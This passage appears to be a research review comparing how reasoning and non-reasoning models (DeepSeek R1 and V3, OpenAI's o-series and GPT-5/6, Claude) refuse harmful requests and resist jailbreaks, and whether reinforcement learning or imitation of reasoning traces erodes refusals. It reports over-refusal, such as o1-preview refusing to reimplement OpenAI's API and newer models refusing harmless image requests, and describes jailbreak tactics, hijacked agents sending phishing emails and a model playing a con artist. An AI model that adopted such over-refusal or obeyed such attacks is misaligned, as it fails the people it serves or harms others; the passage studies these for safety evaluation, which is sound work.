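Apart from AIR-Bench, the clearest result in R1's favour on direct requests comes from a test in Chinese. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) found that R1 refused 67.6% of risky questions, compared with 59.8% for V3 (*Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*). The researchers work at the telecoms company China Unicom, and their benchmark follows the same security standard as Ying and colleagues' questions.

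The percentages are based on 463 questions, of which R1 refused 313 and V3 refused 277. All the questions concerned discrimination or the "violation of values", a category that includes political offences such as inciting secession. The difference of 36 refusals is probably not due to chance. But R1 gave only two fewer harmful answers than V3, which gave two (0.43%) to R1's none. No model in the comparison exceeded 2%, including much older and smaller ones, so this harm rate barely distinguishes the models.

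Ying and colleagues got the opposite result in the same language, with higher unsafe rates for R1 in all four categories. The two findings are partly compatible, because R1 could refuse more often than V3 and still give worse answers when it does respond. But the two groups clearly either counted different things as harmful or asked questions of very different difficulty, since they measured harm rates of 0% and 22.5% for the same model in the same language. Zhang and colleagues do not name the judge in their description of the method, which makes it harder to tell which explanation is right.

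They also gave both models multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content. R1 answered 71.4% correctly, against 84.2% for V3. The largest gap was again in the violation of values, where V3 scored 92.0% and R1 scored 64.9%.

One of their examples suggests that R1 sometimes evaded these questions. The question was whether a person who posted "evidence" that Ren'ai Reef belongs to the Philippines was inciting secession. R1 stated China's position on the South China Sea instead of picking an option, while V3 picked the wrong option. If replies like R1's count as wrong, its lower accuracy makes it look worse at recognising risk than it is.

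Other researchers saw similar replies. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, R1 answered a question in Chinese about two fictional countries by describing China's foreign policy. Zhou and colleagues asked it in English why purple carrots should not get US visas, and R1 replied that the People's Republic of China supports equality. R1 seems to have learned set responses for some sensitive subjects, which would raise its refusal rate on the questions China Unicom asked. This explanation would also fit DeepSeek's remark that safety training made R1 refuse some factual questions in Chinese.

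These set responses may help explain why the language matters so much for R1. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* measured the length of R1's chains of thought on questions about cultural values. They were generally 500 to 700 tokens long in English (a token is a word or part of one), but R1 often wrote none in Chinese.

If R1 also skips its reasoning on some risky questions in Chinese, then Chinese-language tests partly measure R1 without reasoning. That would make R1 behave more like V3 in Chinese. Ying and colleagues did find a smaller gap between the two models in Chinese (13 points) than in English (49 points), while V3's own rate differed by less than four points between the languages. The explanation is still a guess, because the evidence of skipped reasoning comes from cultural questions, not harmful requests. Anyone who repeats the Chinese tests could check it by counting how many answers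 included a chain of thought.

### Jailbreaks

The results on jailbreaks conflict more sharply. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is safer.

| Test | Jailbroken prompts | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | In-house questions in jailbreak templates | V3: 36.4% | R1: 85.9% |
| *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* | 200 from HarmBench, rewritten by R1 | V3: 66.0% | R1: 72.5% |
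| Zhou and colleagues | 810 from WildGuard | V3: 84.6% | R1: 73.9% |
| Ying and colleagues | Their own questions with typical jailbreaks | V3: 95–100% in many categories | R1: typically 80–95% |
| *FlagEval Findings Report* | 96 new prompts | V3-0324: 66.7% | R1-0528: 39.6% |
| *FlagEval Findings Report* | The same 96 | V3.1, thinking off: 34.4% | V3.1, thinking on: 25.0% |

Two of these differences are small enough to be chance. R1's disadvantage in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* amounts to 13 prompts out of 200, and the benefit of thinking in V3.1 amounts to nine out of 96. The other four are harder to attribute to chance. Ying and colleagues' result deserves particular weight because people reviewed all of both models' answers in this part of the study. Zhou and colleagues give two inconsistent figures for R1 on WildGuard, a collection of jailbreak prompts: the 73.9% in the table, and a safety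 rate of 33.2%, which implies 66.8% on the table's measure. R1 does better than V3 by either figure.

The results probably differ mainly because the evaluators used different attacks. DeepSeek attached ready-made templates to its questions, and V3 resisted most of them. Some other groups relied more on disguising the request itself. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, R1 wrote the attacks after seeing four examples, and it presented one request for a poison recipe as background research for a thriller. The FlagEval team created new variants of tactics from WildTeaming, an earlier project on jailbreaks.

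A reasoning model has a chance to recognise a disguised harmful request before it answers. Zhou and colleagues found cases in which a reasoning model identified the hazard in its chain of thought and then gave a relatively safe response. Ready-made jailbreak templates are easier to recognise without reasoning, and V3's safety training may have included similar ones. That would explain why V3 did well in DeepSeek's test and poorly elsewhere, but not why it failed almost every time when Ying and colleagues used typical jailbreak methods.

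Reasoning does not reliably protect R1 either. Zhou and colleagues describe three ways it failed on jailbreaks. Sometimes R1 noted the danger but did what the user asked anyway, sometimes it considered the danger but believed the jailbreak's cover story, and sometimes it never considered safety at all. Even in the tests that favour R1, its attack success rate was far above that of the safest models. In the *FlagEval Findings Report*, the rate was 39.6% for R1-0528 and 0% for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on the same jailbreaks.

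### What the judges read and what they counted

Differences in judges' strictness only partly explain the disagreement, because each study used the same judge for V3 and R1. A stricter judge raises both models' rates, but it changes the gap between them much only if the models write different kinds of answers, such as one adding more detail or more disclaimers.

The strictness of the grading matters more when the gap between scores is small. The FlagEval team also used GPT-4.1 mini to check the reasoning models' output and mark answers that contained enough detail for a harmful activity. It marked 19.2% of V3.1's answers with thinking on, compared with 26.7% under the StrongREJECT grading. That 7.5-point difference between grading methods is larger than the 1.6-point change in score from switching thinking on.

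Whether the judge reads the chain of thought can matter a good deal more. Zhou and colleagues applied the same judging prompt separately to R1's reasoning and to its final answers. The reasoning was less safe on all four benchmarks they checked:

| Benchmark | V3's answers safe | R1's answers safe | R1's reasoning safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 38.8% | 51.6% | 48.5% |
| MITRE | 14.6% | 7.4% | 4.8% |
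| Code interpreter abuse | 82.2% | 49.6% | 38.9% |
| WildGuard jailbreaks | 15.4% | 33.2% | 18.9% |

R1 and V3 rank in the same order on every benchmark whether or not R1's reasoning is scored. But on jailbreaks, R1's advantage over V3 shrinks from 17.8 points to 3.5 when the reasoning is scored, so anyone who can read it gets harmful material from R1 almost as often as from V3.

R1's harmful reasoning varied in severity. In a more serious case, R1 was asked how to infiltrate the United Nations' networks. It listed phishing and attacks through suppliers in its chain of thought, then noted that this was illegal and refused. The refusal is of little use because the user can already read the list. In the milder cases, R1 recognised the problem early and looked for a legitimate way to help. When asked how to get reworded articles past plagiarism checkers, for example, it considered honest paraphrasing,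 though the judge might still flag some general information in its reasoning.

The *FlagEval Findings Report* found much less harmful content in the newer models' reasoning. GPT-4.1 mini marked such content in the reasoning of 6.7% of R1-0528's outputs and none of V3.1's. The report also found that R1-0528's reasoning identified every harmful prompt as potentially controversial, yet 31.9% of the answers contained enough detail to be harmful. Those answers were evidently not caused by a failure to recognize the problem.

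In the other comparisons, it is unclear how much of R1's output the judge saw. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* sets out to assess both responses and chains of thought but reports a single rate for R1. Ying and colleagues count an attack as successful when the response contains unsafe text, but their definition does not specify whether the response includes the chain of thought. If their judges read the chain of thought, some of R1's very high unsafe rate in English could come from unsafe reasoning that ended in an acceptable answer. If R1 often skips its reasoning in Chinese, this effect would be smaller there, which would be consistent with the lower unsafe rate they found in Chinese.

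### Are R1's unsafe answers more harmful?

An unsafe rate counts a vague unsafe answer the same as a detailed plan. Zhou and colleagues tried to measure the difference with two reward models, ArmoRM and QRM, which predict scores for 19 attributes of a response. They averaged the scores for the two attributes that represent helpfulness, reasoning that an unsafe answer to a malicious question is more harmful when it is more helpful.

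They scored only the AIR-Bench questions that both models in a pair had answered unsafely, which sensibly keeps refusals from lowering a model's score. R1's answers scored higher for helpfulness than V3's. Judging from their examples, R1 tended to give more details and organise them better.

A reward model may give higher scores to long, neatly structured answers whether or not the content is useful. R1's answers were longer and more structured, and the main analysis describes no adjustment for length. Longer answers can also be more helpful, so removing the effect of length entirely would be wrong too. A fairer check would compare answers of similar length, or ask experts whether the added detail is correct and would help someone, since a reward model with 8 billion parameters is unlikely to judge accurately whether a step in a chemical procedure works.

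The phishing test supports the same conclusion. Llama 3.3 graded the attackers' skill on a scale from 0 to 5. R1 scored 3.78 for persuasion and 3.03 for argumentation, compared with 2.58 and 2.23 for V3. Their scores for building rapport with the victim were close, at 1.86 and 1.70. Both models attacked in all 200 conversations, so refusals did not affect which conversations were scored. Llama 3.3 could favour longer messages, but a score for persuading a particular person is closer to a measure of real harm than a general helpfulness score is.

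If these measurements are roughly right, R1 gave unsafe answers less often than V3 on AIR-Bench, but its unsafe answers were more useful to someone with bad intentions. Whether R1 is the safer model on that benchmark depends on how one weighs the frequency of unsafe answers against their usefulness to such a person.

### Tests that did not include V3

Shortly after R1's release, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 jailbreak prompts on it. R1 blocked none of them, as Fortune (2025) reported, while OpenAI's o1-preview gave harmful responses to 26%. According to Zhang and colleagues, the requests came from HarmBench. Zero refusals in 50 attempts is strong evidence that R1 had very little protection against this attack, but the test doesn't show whether V3 would have done just as badly. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which has the same limitation, reports that R1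 gave ten times as many unsafe responses as o3-mini, and that R1's were often more detailed and easier to confirm as unsafe.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 against four American models. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reports that R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

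The jailbreak figure for R1-0528 is more than twice the 39.6% that the FlagEval team measured for the same version, which again shows how much the result depends on the attack. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek's models and 5 to 12% for the American ones, slightly different from NIST's figures. It also reports that CAISI ran the models from local weights rather than through the vendors' services. That can't be true of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Anthropic's Opus 4, whose weights are not public. CAISI may therefore have tested these American models with their providers' external safeguards and DeepSeek's models without any. The fourth American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, has open weights, but NIST's announcement gives no separate result for it.

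NIST calls R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, which would put it ahead of V3.1. This ranking can't be used to compare reasoning with non-reasoning, because NIST does not say in the announcement whether V3.1's thinking mode was on.

CAISI evaluated another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in April 2026, using its maximum thinking setting. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* covers capability and cost but does not test refusals or jailbreaks, so it does not show whether thinking makes V4 more or less safe.

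## Did OpenAI's and Anthropic's reasoning models refuse less than their predecessors?

OpenAI's first reasoning models refused more than GPT-4o, the non-reasoning model OpenAI compared them with, and were harder to jailbreak in OpenAI's own tests. Safety scores have mostly stayed level or risen from one reasoning model to the next, though both OpenAI and Anthropic report declines in particular areas. These figures come from system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's tests and safeguards. Because system cards describe released models, all of which have had safety training, they are good evidence of how the models behaved at launch but much weaker evidence of how reinforcement learning affected them.

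### From GPT-4o to o4-mini

The o1 figures below come from OpenAI's system card (December 2024). The o3-mini figures come from OpenAI (January 2025), and the o3 and o4-mini figures come from OpenAI (April 2025).

An automated grader checked the answers. For harmful requests and jailbreaks, the score reflects how often the model followed OpenAI's content policy, whether it refused or replied safely. For harmless requests, it is the share the model answered. Higher scores are better in every column.

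| Models compared | Standard harmful requests | Harder harmful requests | StrongREJECT jailbreaks | Human-written jailbreaks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 99% → 100% | 71% → 92% | 22% → 72% | 86% → 94% | 91% → 93% |
| GPT-4o → o3-mini | 100% → 100% | 80% → 90% | 37% → 73% | 97% → 97% | 90% → 92% |
| o1 → o3 | 94–100% → 98–100% by category | 92% → 92% | 97% → 97% | 97% → 100% | 86% → 84% |
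| o1 → o4-mini | 94–100% → 93–100% by category | 92% → 90% | 97% → 96% | 97% → 99% | 86% → 81% |

The first row covers older models, from 2024, but it is one of only two that compare a reasoning model with an ordinary one. In both, scores on the standard test stayed level near the maximum, while scores on harder requests and StrongREJECT rose. From o1 to its successors, no overall score on harmful requests or jailbreaks changed by more than three points. The share of harmless requests answered fell slightly for o3 and by five points for o4-mini.

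The rows don't form a single series, because OpenAI reran the comparisons with the latest versions of its older models. GPT-4o's score on the harder requests rose from 71% in the o1 card to 80% almost two months later. The test probably did not get easier, since o1-mini scored 93% both times, although OpenAI may have reused that figure. If GPT-4o improved, an update to a non-reasoning model closed about two fifths of its original gap with o1. Some of o1's original lead could then have come from newer safety training that GPT-4o had not yet received.

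OpenAI also changed how it scored StrongREJECT. In the first two cards, the score measures how safe a model was against the most effective 10% of jailbreak techniques for each prompt. In the April card, it is the share of safe outputs. The rise in o1's score from 72% to 97% therefore doesn't show that the model became safer.

The o1 model OpenAI released in December 2024 did worse on several tests than o1-preview, an early version released that September. The StrongREJECT score fell from 84% to 72%. On harder requests for help with non-violent wrongdoing, the share of safe responses fell from 96.1% to 86.6%. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the commentator thezvi argues that the checkpoint OpenAI tested was not the o1 it released, and was perhaps less safe than o1-preview. OpenAI warned that the released model's scores might differ slightly from those it reported.

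### Did the models just refuse more?

A model can raise its safety score by refusing everything that looks suspicious. In the o3-mini system card, OpenAI reports refusal rates from a test in which red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, saw anonymised answers from three models side by side. Both reasoning models refused more of the queries than GPT-4o did: 56% for a near-final version of o3-mini and 63.5% for o1, compared with 34.2% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek similarly found that o1 rejected about half of the sensitive questions in DeepSeek's test. OpenAI notes that not all of the red teamers' queries called for a refusal, but outside raters judged both reasoning models' answers safer than GPT-4o's in about 82% of match-ups.

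The extra refusals did not extend much to ordinary harmless requests. As the table shows, o1 and o3-mini answered slightly more of these than GPT-4o did. On XSTest, o1 answered 93.6% of the questions and GPT-4o 92.4%. In the later card, o3-mini and GPT-4o both answered 88%.

OpenAI's o1 refused far fewer requests with images than GPT-4o did, and this was mostly an improvement. GPT-4o answered only 48% of harmless requests that combined text and images, while o1 answered 96%. On harmful requests of this kind, the share of safe responses fell from 99% to 96%.

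For image generation, however, o3 and o4-mini refused more harmless requests than GPT-4o. Both models generate images by calling a separate tool, which they may refuse to do. OpenAI tested this with prompts that people wrote to be difficult. GPT-4o accepted 86% of the harmless ones, o4-mini 64% and o3 55%. The share of safe results rose from 96% for GPT-4o to 98% for both newer models. OpenAI describes the three models as performing at parity, which is fair for safety but leaves out a large increase in over-refusal.

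o1-preview also showed an early sign of over-refusal when tested as an agent. OpenAI reported that the model frequently refused to write a program reimplementing OpenAI's own API, which lowered its score on a task meant to measure capability.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

Comparisons between reasoning models and ordinary models largely disappear with GPT-5. OpenAI lists o3 as the predecessor of gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version, and GPT-4o as the predecessor of gpt-5-main, the faster version. Comparing gpt-5-thinking with o3 can show whether safety declined from one reasoning model to the next, but both were trained with outcome-based reinforcement learning, so the baseline would already include any loss of safety from the first round of that training.

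OpenAI also trained all the GPT-5 models with a new safety method it calls safe-completions. Later system cards report the "safe completion rate", the share of responses and actions that OpenAI's policies allow. A refusal and a careful partial answer count equally, so this rate is a poor measure of how often a model refuses.

OpenAI also changed its tests. Its models had scored almost perfectly on the standard requests, so it introduced harder "Production Benchmarks" based on real conversations. According to the GPT-5.1 card, OpenAI built them around cases its existing models did not yet handle well.

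Building a benchmark from an old model's failures is a sensible way to find problems, but it favours new models. Suppose an old and a new model each mishandle 5% of all conversations, but different ones. The benchmark would make the new model look much safer. A rising score on such a benchmark is therefore weaker evidence of progress than the same rise on a set chosen independently of either model.

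OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra performed on par with or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across the safety evaluations. OpenAI ran the tests on the model alone, without the filters it uses in production. Compared with Sol:

- Its safe completion rate on challenging requests stayed level or rose, depending on the category.
- It resisted jailbreaks better, both in a fixed set of prompts and against attackers that adapt over several turns.
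- It refused fewer harmless requests and added fewer unnecessary caveats.
- With image inputs it generally improved. Its score for hateful content fell, but not by a statistically significant amount.

The fixed jailbreak set has the same bias as the production benchmarks. OpenAI had attacker models generate the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and acknowledges that it expects those models to refuse less often. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to create training data. This helps rule out the possibility that Astra merely memorised its training attacks, but Sol is still at a disadvantage.

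The multi-turn result is more convincing because those attackers could probe each model and change their approach. The scoring is also strict. If an attacker gets ten attempts, the model passes only if it withstands all ten.

OpenAI acknowledged regressions in jailbreak resistance in its next release of reasoning models, GPT-6.2, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It said it had then adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, which thezvi thinks only partly fixed the problem. The statement does not link the regressions to rewards for correct answers.

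### Losses within categories

OpenAI summarises the results of o3 and o4-mini on the harder requests as approximately on par with o1's. This is accurate for the total but not for threatening hate speech, where the share of safe responses fell from 91% for o1 to 82% for both newer models. For instructions on self-harm, the share rose from 85% to 100%.

Some apparent losses are based on very few prompts. o4-mini scored 93% on standard requests for extremist propaganda, while o1 and o3 scored 100%. That category has only 30 prompts, and o4-mini refused 28 of them.

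The o1 system card also reports a test in which o1 did worse than GPT-4o. OpenAI and the security company Gray Swan invited people to jailbreak the models in a public arena. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, so lower is safer.

| Type of output sought | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | 3.5% | 6% |
| Harmful text from a prompt with an image | 4% | 5% |
| Malicious code | 6% | 5% |

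For violence and self-harm, an attack counted as successful if OpenAI's moderation classifier gave the answer a high enough score. OpenAI reviewed the data and concluded that o1's answers were longer and more detailed once its refusals were bypassed, so more of them crossed the threshold. If that is right, o1's failures were worse, though it may not have been easier to break. In a separate comparison, red teamers rated o1 safer than GPT-4o in about 60% of conversations. When they preferred GPT-4o, it was often because o1 had added detail to dangerous advice. Zhou and colleagues found the same tendency in R1.

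A second arena gave the opposite ranking. In January 2025, attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time against o1, 3.6% against o3-mini and 4.0% against GPT-4o. The topics were different, and an attack counted as successful only if it triggered the moderation classifier and a second classifier also found complete, actionable steps or harmful content. With success rates this low, the choice of topics and grading can easily change which model appears safer.

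o3 and o4-mini also had a different kind of regression: on PersonQA, a set of factual questions about people, o1 gave made-up answers 16% of the time, o3 33% and o4-mini 48%.

### Anthropic's recent models

In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model responded harmlessly to slightly fewer single-turn harmful requests than Claude Opus 5, mainly because of questions about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it handled requests about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but requests about surveillance and influence operations worse. It rarely refused harmless requests.

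Opus 5.5's refusals declined most clearly when it worked as an agent, writing code or operating a computer. Anthropic tested this without the additional safeguards it uses in production. Opus 5.5 helped with more legitimate and dual-use security tasks than any other model in that evaluation (dual-use work could serve either defence or attack). It also refused the fewest malicious requests.

Those two results could mean that rewards for finishing tasks made the model more compliant in general. They could also mean that Anthropic decided to reduce over-refusal in security work, which it would have done through safety training rather than rewards for correct results. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

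Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes Mythos 5.1's harmlessness results as mixed compared with those of Mythos 5. Like OpenAI's later cards, these comparisons can only show changes from one generation to the next, because none of them compares a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one.

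### Thinking on and thinking off

Since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, Anthropic has offered models with a setting called extended thinking, which users can switch on to make the model write a chain of thought before it answers. Comparing the same model with the setting on and off is not equivalent to comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one.

The model has the same weights whether thinking is on or off. If reinforcement learning weakened its refusals by changing those weights, the loss would probably appear in both settings. For example, if a model refused 95% of harmful requests before reasoning training and 80% afterwards in both settings, comparing the two settings would not reveal the drop.

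Switching reasoning on and off shows whether writing a chain of thought changes how the finished model responds to a request. But, as with Qwen3, the model may have learned its behaviour in the two settings from different examples. Only comparing the same model before and after reasoning training would capture both the change in the weights and the influence of the written reasoning.

OpenAI reported that when it tested Claude models, they did better in one jailbreak scenario with reasoning disabled. Latif and colleagues found a difference in the same direction for Qwen3, but the FlagEval team found that DeepSeek-V3.1 resisted slightly more jailbreaks with thinking on.

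A single scenario is weak evidence. In another of OpenAI's scenarios, Claude performed about as well as o3 after OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes. Such mistakes could also affect a comparison of Claude's two settings, especially if the grader treats answers differently depending on their length or style.

### The missing checkpoint

The rise from GPT-4o to o1 does not show that reasoning training leaves safety unharmed, because OpenAI has not documented that o1 was trained from GPT-4o. The o1 card names no starting model and describes the pretraining data only in general terms, so the two models may differ in their base model, their data and every later stage of training.

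OpenAI also trained o1 to be safe, and says the model inherited the refusal training of earlier models. By the time it published the o3-mini system card, OpenAI was also crediting deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety policies, and reported that this method had required new safety data. A higher score than GPT-4o's therefore reflects the whole training process, including the safety training meant to raise that score.

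Two quite different histories would produce the same card:

| Stage | No erosion | Erosion, then repair |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 85% safe | 85% safe |
| After rewards for correct answers | 85% safe | 60% safe |
| After safety training | 92% safe | 92% safe |

The percentages are invented, but readers of a card that reports only the last row couldn't tell which column it came from. Developers may also mix the two kinds of training, which would leave no separate middle row to measure. Something like the right-hand column did happen with the GPT-6.2 models, when OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance fall and adjusted the models before release.

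A fall in the final score, such as Opus 5.5's, is just as ambiguous, because the developer may have chosen a more permissive policy or put less effort into one category.

Suitable checkpoints probably exist, because OpenAI gave outside red teamers snapshots of the o1 models "at different stages of training and mitigation maturity" between August and December 2024. It did not publish refusal scores for each stage. In the vision tests of o3 and o4-mini, red teamers also saw several checkpoints of each model, but OpenAI combined the checkpoints' results.

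### The models that OpenAI calls "pre-mitigation"

The closest thing to an intermediate checkpoint in the cards is a set of research models that OpenAI never released. OpenAI calls them "pre-mitigation" models and uses them to measure dangerous capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide. According to the o3-mini card, they go through their own later training, which teaches them to be helpful and not to refuse even when the answer would be unsafe. They are therefore not snapshots from just before safety training, although the name suggests that.

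The table shows the safe share on the harder requests.

| Category | GPT-4o | o3-mini, pre-mitigation | o3-mini, released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening harassment | 85% | 83% | 88% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 84% | 83% | 90% |
| Sexual exploitation | 77% | 52% | 93% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 67% | 81% | 93% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 73% | 86% | 92% |

The released o3-mini was safer than the pre-mitigation version in every category, by up to 41 points. OpenAI had trained the pre-mitigation version not to refuse, and that training could explain its low score on sexual exploitation. The score therefore does not measure the effect of rewarding correct answers.

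In both categories of wrongdoing, the pre-mitigation model was also safer than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to refuse. OpenAI doesn't explain this. Perhaps the training against refusals was incomplete, or a small model had fewer harmful details to give.

The pre-mitigation versions of the earlier models are even harder to interpret. On standard requests about sexual exploitation, the share of safe responses was 57% for pre-mitigation o1-preview, 96% for pre-mitigation o1 and 99% for pre-mitigation o1-mini. Pre-mitigation o1-mini scored at least as high as the released o1-mini in all twelve categories, which would be odd for a model with no safety training. The pre-mitigation models may have had some already, since the o1 card says only that they lack the "additional" safety training of released ones.

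These high scores are still mild evidence against the most drastic version of the erosion hypothesis. If reasoning training had wiped out refusals and nothing had restored them, pre-mitigation o1 should have answered many harmful requests. Instead, it responded safely to at least 96% of requests in every category of the standard test. But that test is easy, and the cards do not give pre-mitigation o1's results on the harder one.

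The o1-preview card reports a larger effect in a simulated fraud, where one model plays a con artist and tries to get a payment from GPT-4o, which plays the victim. Over 1,000 conversations, o1-preview obtained a payment in 25.8% before safety mitigations and 11.6% in the released version. For o1-mini, the rate fell from 14.8% to 0.7%. OpenAI attributes the reductions mainly to refusals. GPT-4o as the con artist succeeded in only 1.1%, so the released o1-preview obtained payments about ten times as often. It may have refused less often than GPT-4o or been more persuasive, and the payment rate does not show which.

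The safeguards also made o3-mini answer fewer harmless questions. The pre-mitigation model answered 99% of those in XSTest, compared with 88% for the released model. Most of the drop came from questions about discrimination in nonsensical situations, where the share answered fell from 100% to 48%, and questions about the private details of fictional characters, where it fell from 92% to 56%.

Anthropic trained a comparable "helpful-only" variant of Opus 5.5, with reduced safety training, and used it to measure how well the model could run a simulated influence campaign. The variant was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. Like OpenAI's pre-mitigation models, it lets testers see what a model can do without refusals, but it can't show whether reasoning training had weakened those refusals beforehand.

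## Is reinforcement learning the cause, or imitation of reasoning traces?

Developers make reasoning models mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate reasoning traces, often written by a stronger model. Many models, including R1, were trained with both, so a loss of safety could come from either.

The most direct comparison so far suggests that imitating reasoning traces harms safety more than reinforcement learning does. But it doesn't rule out harm from reinforcement learning. The average result for reinforcement learning is reassuring only because of one starting model that was already very unsafe, and a controlled experiment on small models found that reinforcement learning on simple number tasks can remove many refusals.

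### A before-and-after test of both methods

Cho and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models before and after training. Six of their comparisons involve reinforcement learning, five on mathematics and one on code, and two involve SFT on reasoning traces. Every model received the same 1,418 harmful instructions, 1,000 from BeaverTails and the rest from four other datasets, and the HarmBench classifier labelled the answers. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after SFT.

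They report the rates separately for each dataset. The shares of harmful responses below pool all 1,418 instructions and match both averages. MATH500, a set of competition problems, measures how much mathematics each model learned.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after | MATH500 before | MATH500 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | RL, maths | 26.0% | 28.6% | 64.6% | 78.2% |
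| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | RL, maths (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% | 63.6% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | RL, maths (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% | 63.6% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, maths | 14.5% | 16.9% | 77.2% | 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, code | 14.5% | 15.2% | 77.2% | not given |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL, maths | 9.8% | 13.8% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% | 81.6% | 93.2% |
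| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% | 81.6% | 91.6% |

The last two rows are good evidence that imitating reasoning traces can damage safety. OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B both started from an instruction-tuned model that refused most harmful requests, so they had safe behavior to lose. After training, they had similar mathematics scores but their harmful rates differed by 19 points, so learning to reason by imitation does not always do the same amount of damage. The amount may depend on which traces the developers chose, or on settings such as the learning rate, which mattered in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

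It is less clear which part of this training caused the rise. Qi and colleagues weakened refusals by fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data, so fine-tuning itself might explain much of it. Testing that requires comparing models fine-tuned on similar data with and without the reasoning. If the classifier scored the models' reasoning traces as well as their answers, some of the rise could also come from content that appeared only in the traces.

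### Why a reward for correct answers might leave safety alone

Cho and colleagues also offer a proof. They treat the model's output as a choice among a finite number of paths, which are patterns the text could follow. On a prompt x, the starting model takes path r with probability p_ref(r | x). Path r earns the reward with probability g(r) and is safe with probability s(r). They assume that training changes how often the model takes each path but not g(r) or s(r).

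For each prompt, the distribution that maximises the expected reward minus the KL penalty, with its coefficient β, is:

$$p^{*}(r \mid x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(r \mid x)\, e^{g(r)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{r} p_{\mathrm{ref}}(r \mid x)\, e^{g(r)/\beta}$$

For any distribution q, the objective simplifies to β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of q from p*. The first term is the same for every q, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when q equals p*, so p* maximizes the objective.

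Training therefore multiplies the probability of each path by a weight, w(r) = exp(g(r)/β), and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The expected safety after training is the average of s times w under the starting model, divided by the average of w. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which gives:

$$\mathbb{E}_{*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]}$$

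Safety falls when unsafe paths earn the reward more often than safe ones, because the covariance between safety and reward is then negative. If both are equally likely to earn it, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. Some rewards favour violations, but an answer key for maths problems gives no obvious advantage to harmful text.

Cho and colleagues prove that when the covariance isn't zero, the change is at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the trained and starting distributions. Chi-squared divergence is another measure of how far apart two distributions are.

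Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1. Refusing is safe and earns no reward, while complying is unsafe and always earns a reward of 1. The weight on refusing is then exp(0) = 1, and the weight on complying is exp(1/β), which grows rapidly as β shrinks.

| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on complying | 2.72 | about 22,000 |
| Probability of refusing after training | 0.77 | 0.0004 |
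| Fall in safety | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Upper limit from the proof | 0.44 | 3.0 |

At β = 1 the calculation is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 2.72), which is about 0.77. The covariance formula gives the same result. At β = 0.1 the model almost never refuses. The upper bound on the change in safety is then about 3, which rules nothing out because safety is a probability and can't change by more than 1. Cho and colleagues describe safety drift as "explicitly bounded" even in unfavourable cases, which is mathematically true, but the bound offers no practical protection at a low β.

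### What the proof leaves out

In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the reward does not favour complying with harmful requests, because the training contains none. Almost every path on a maths problem is safe, so s hardly varies and the covariance is close to zero. If a harmful request did appear and the maths reward scored every answer to it 0, all the weights would be equal and the covariance would be zero.

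The proof finds the best distribution for each prompt separately, as if the model stored a list of probabilities for every prompt, but a real model uses the same weights for all prompts. Training on maths problems can therefore also change how it responds to a request for malware. If training made the model more compliant in general, its behaviour would shift in the direction of the worked example even though nobody rewarded compliance.

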